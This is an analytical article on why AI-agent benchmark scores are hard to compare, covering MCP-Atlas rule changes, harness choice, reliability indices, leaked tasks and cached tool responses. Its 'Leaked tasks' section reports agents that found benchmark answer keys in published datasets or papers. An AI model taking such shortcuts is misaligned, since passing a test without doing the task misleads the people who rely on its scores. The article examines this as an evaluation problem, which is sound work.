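Twenty runs per task give precise averages, but only for one setup. In August 2026, Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reported a pass@1 of 37.91% for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues' table has 32.09% for the same model on the same 507 tasks, and the score fell in all five fields. Random variation between runs would move such an average by about half a point, so either the setup or the model behind the name must have changed. GPT-5.4 scored 65.36% in both sources.

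The simulated customers weren't quite the same for every agent either. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the customers' replies for invented or contradictory facts. The checkers flagged 6.3% overall, ranging from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, GPT-5.2 may have had a less dependable customer, perhaps because of how it asked its questions.

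### MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a change in test rules can affect scores. It contains 1,000 tasks that people wrote for 36 real MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) with 220 tools in total. An agent sees 6 to 37 tools per task and needs two to eight of them. The request never names a tool, and 98.6% of tasks need tools from at least two servers. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, says the tasks need three to six calls, but the reference solutions average 9.8 steps.

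The score depends only on the final answer. The task's author splits the correct answer into claims, 4.7 on average, and a language model gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how fully the agent's answer contains it. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. In one task, the agent has to fetch the abstract of a paper on advertising and find the company's three campaigns that tie for most engaging. GLM 4.5 got the paper right but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place, so its answer contained only two of the five claims, and it failed with a score of 0.4.

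A run can pass without a fully correct answer. If the trip for three had four claims (hotel A, train T1, the return train and a total of 2,910 yuan), the run that reported the wrong total would score exactly 0.75 and pass. The lucky run would also pass, because the judge doesn't check the calls.

The best score on Scale AI's benchmark rose from 62.3% in late 2025, by Claude Opus 4.5, to 83.6% by June 2026, by Gemini 3.5 Flash. In April 2026, Scale AI simultaneously upgraded the judge, made the harness retry tools after temporary errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. The old limit favoured models that send several calls in one message, since each message used up a turn.

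Scale AI then scored the older models again, so readers can estimate the effect of the rules by comparing the scores of models that appear on both lists. It had published the older scores when it released half of the tasks.

| Model | Score under the old rules | Score under the new rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | 7.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | 16.2 points |
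| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | 15.7 points |

The best of the late-2025 models scores 70.3% under the new rules. Of the 21.3-point rise in the top score, about 8 points therefore come from the rule change and about 13 from newer models. This split is approximate because only the new scores are listed with a reasoning setting for the two Claude models, and a different setting could account for some of the gain. The gains also vary too much between models to convert a new score to its old equivalent by subtracting a fixed number of points. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was eight points behind Opus 4.5 under the old rules and is now level with it.

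The effects of the three changes can't be separated, because no model has a score with only one of them. The judge alone probably doesn't explain gains of 16 points, since each agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points when Bandi and colleagues had three different 2026 models judge the same answers. The retries also change what the benchmark tests, because the harness now handles some temporary failures that agents used to have to handle themselves.

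The newest scores on Scale AI's leaderboard are 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5, each plus or minus about two points. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, isn't listed. The leaderboard is easy to misquote because its explanatory text still gives 62.3% as the top score, while the table below it lists Opus 4.5 at 69.8%.

The reasons for failure have also shifted. In the older analysis, agents made no tool call at all in 36.0% of failures on average. In Bandi and colleagues' analysis of 20 mostly newer models, that share was 10.5%, and 63.3% of failures came from errors such as misreading the task, stopping early or drawing the wrong conclusion from good results. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 41.4% of its failures and GPT-5.5 in only 3.6%, but GPT-5.5 more often misused evidence it had already collected. Some of the overall shift may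 be due to different rules, since the two analyses didn't compare the same models.

### Harness and reasoning effort

MCP-Atlas holds the harness fixed, so it can't show how the ranking would change with another one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) varied the harness in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 and covered nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service.

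On a web-navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, for scores two points apart. Those two runs differ in both model and harness, so the price difference can't be attributed to the harness alone. A cleaner test ran the same models with a general-purpose harness and with one written for the benchmark. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repairs and 9 of 12 on reproducing scientific papers. SafeActBench found that a harness can also change how a model fails.

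Their best-known result, stated in the abstract, is that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The detailed result is weaker, since accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, about 18 would be lower by chance without ties, and ties would raise the number that were equal or lower. The comparisons therefore suggest that the extra effort didn't reliably help, but they don't show that it did harm. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.2 got almost no plans right without reasoning.

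Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or harness. They analysed a later and larger set of runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, together with runs from a second collection called Harbor Index, 22 benchmarks in all. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and can be written as

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_H}}.$$

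Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation between models that persists across conditions, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is how much their relative standing depends on the task, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is how much it depends on the harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ is everything else. The benchmark has $n_T$ tasks and uses $n_H$ harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms but does not change $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H$. If $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is as large as $\sigma_M^2$ and there are two harnesses, $R$ cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks there are. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.8.

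For rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, the index was between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the models themselves, it was between 0.15 and 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough, because the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have only two or three harnesses each. Even so, people can trust a ranking if they will use the tested harness, but should be much more cautious if they will use a different one. Hardy and colleagues also project that the index for a ranking meant to hold across varied kinds of agent work would rise from 0.44 to 0.75 if the same number of tasks came from nine benchmarks instead of one.

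Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that services that resell access may run a compressed version under the same name.

### Leaked tasks

Kapoor and colleagues searched the records of their runs for shortcuts. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, the agent found the answer key in the published dataset or in a paper. They also found that a harness in τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples. They noticed this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

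A common defence against leakage is to keep some tasks private. MCP-Atlas made a randomly chosen half of its tasks public. Judging from the scores Scale AI lists for the public half and for all 1,000 tasks, 20 models did about 5.6 points better on average on the public half than on the private half. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% on the public half and about 65.8% on the private half. The public half is probably a little easier by chance, since o3-pro has a gap of nearly nine points and came out in mid-2025, before the tasks were published. Detecting leakage would require comparing each model's gap with that of models too old to have seen the tasks.

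Another defence against prior exposure is to write new tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the software flaws in ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on that test and 39.0% on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new version may be harder, so exposure may account for less than the full drop in each case.

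Corrections to a benchmark also make scores harder to compare. *SEATauBench* uses versions of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks that researchers corrected in 2026, so its results aren't directly comparable with τ-bench scores from 2024.

### Live and cached APIs

MCP-Atlas runs real servers and uses fixed data for tools that read files or databases. Agents run into real rate limits and error messages, but one model may run into more of them than another. This is presumably why Scale AI added retries.

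*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tests agents on cached tool responses. Cheng, Hu and colleagues let several models, including GPT-5.1 and some Qwen models, use ten real travel tools, and saved about 200,000 calls with their responses. An agent that makes a saved call gets the saved response. If no saved call matches, for example because the agent wrote "Beijing City" instead of "Beijing", a language model invents a response from the eight most similar saved calls. This keeps the benchmark stable, but an invented response could include a train that doesn't exist. A newer model that makes different calls will probably match the cache less often and so get more invented data.

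*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) avoids both problems by simulating the applications in code. Its tasks come from workflow patterns at the automation company Zapier, and one task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the simulations have the same required fields and error cases as the real APIs and keep the data local, so every run starts from the same state. A real API can still behave in ways the simulation doesn't reproduce.

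### Scores near the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, differences between models shrink and flaws in the test account for more of the remaining failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The top score on MCP-Atlas is approaching that level at 88.1%. In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts disagreed with 13.5% of the MCP-Atlas verdicts on one agent, more than the 11.9% of tasks that the top model fails. Verdicts can be wrong in either direction, so this doesn't prove that the remaining failures are spurious, but a lead of one or two points at the top means very little.

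AutomationBench has much more room. Four models have scores on both.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 18.1% |

The first and third models are four points apart on MCP-Atlas and 14 points apart on AutomationBench. GPT-6 Astra leads the AutomationBench comparison with 41.4%. OpenAI published these scores, and each is the model's best result at any reasoning effort. Picking the best of several noisy results raises scores, most of all for models run at the most settings. Thinkingbox tested GPT-6 Astra only at medium effort, with replies capped at 4,096 tokens, and it came fifth on pass@1.
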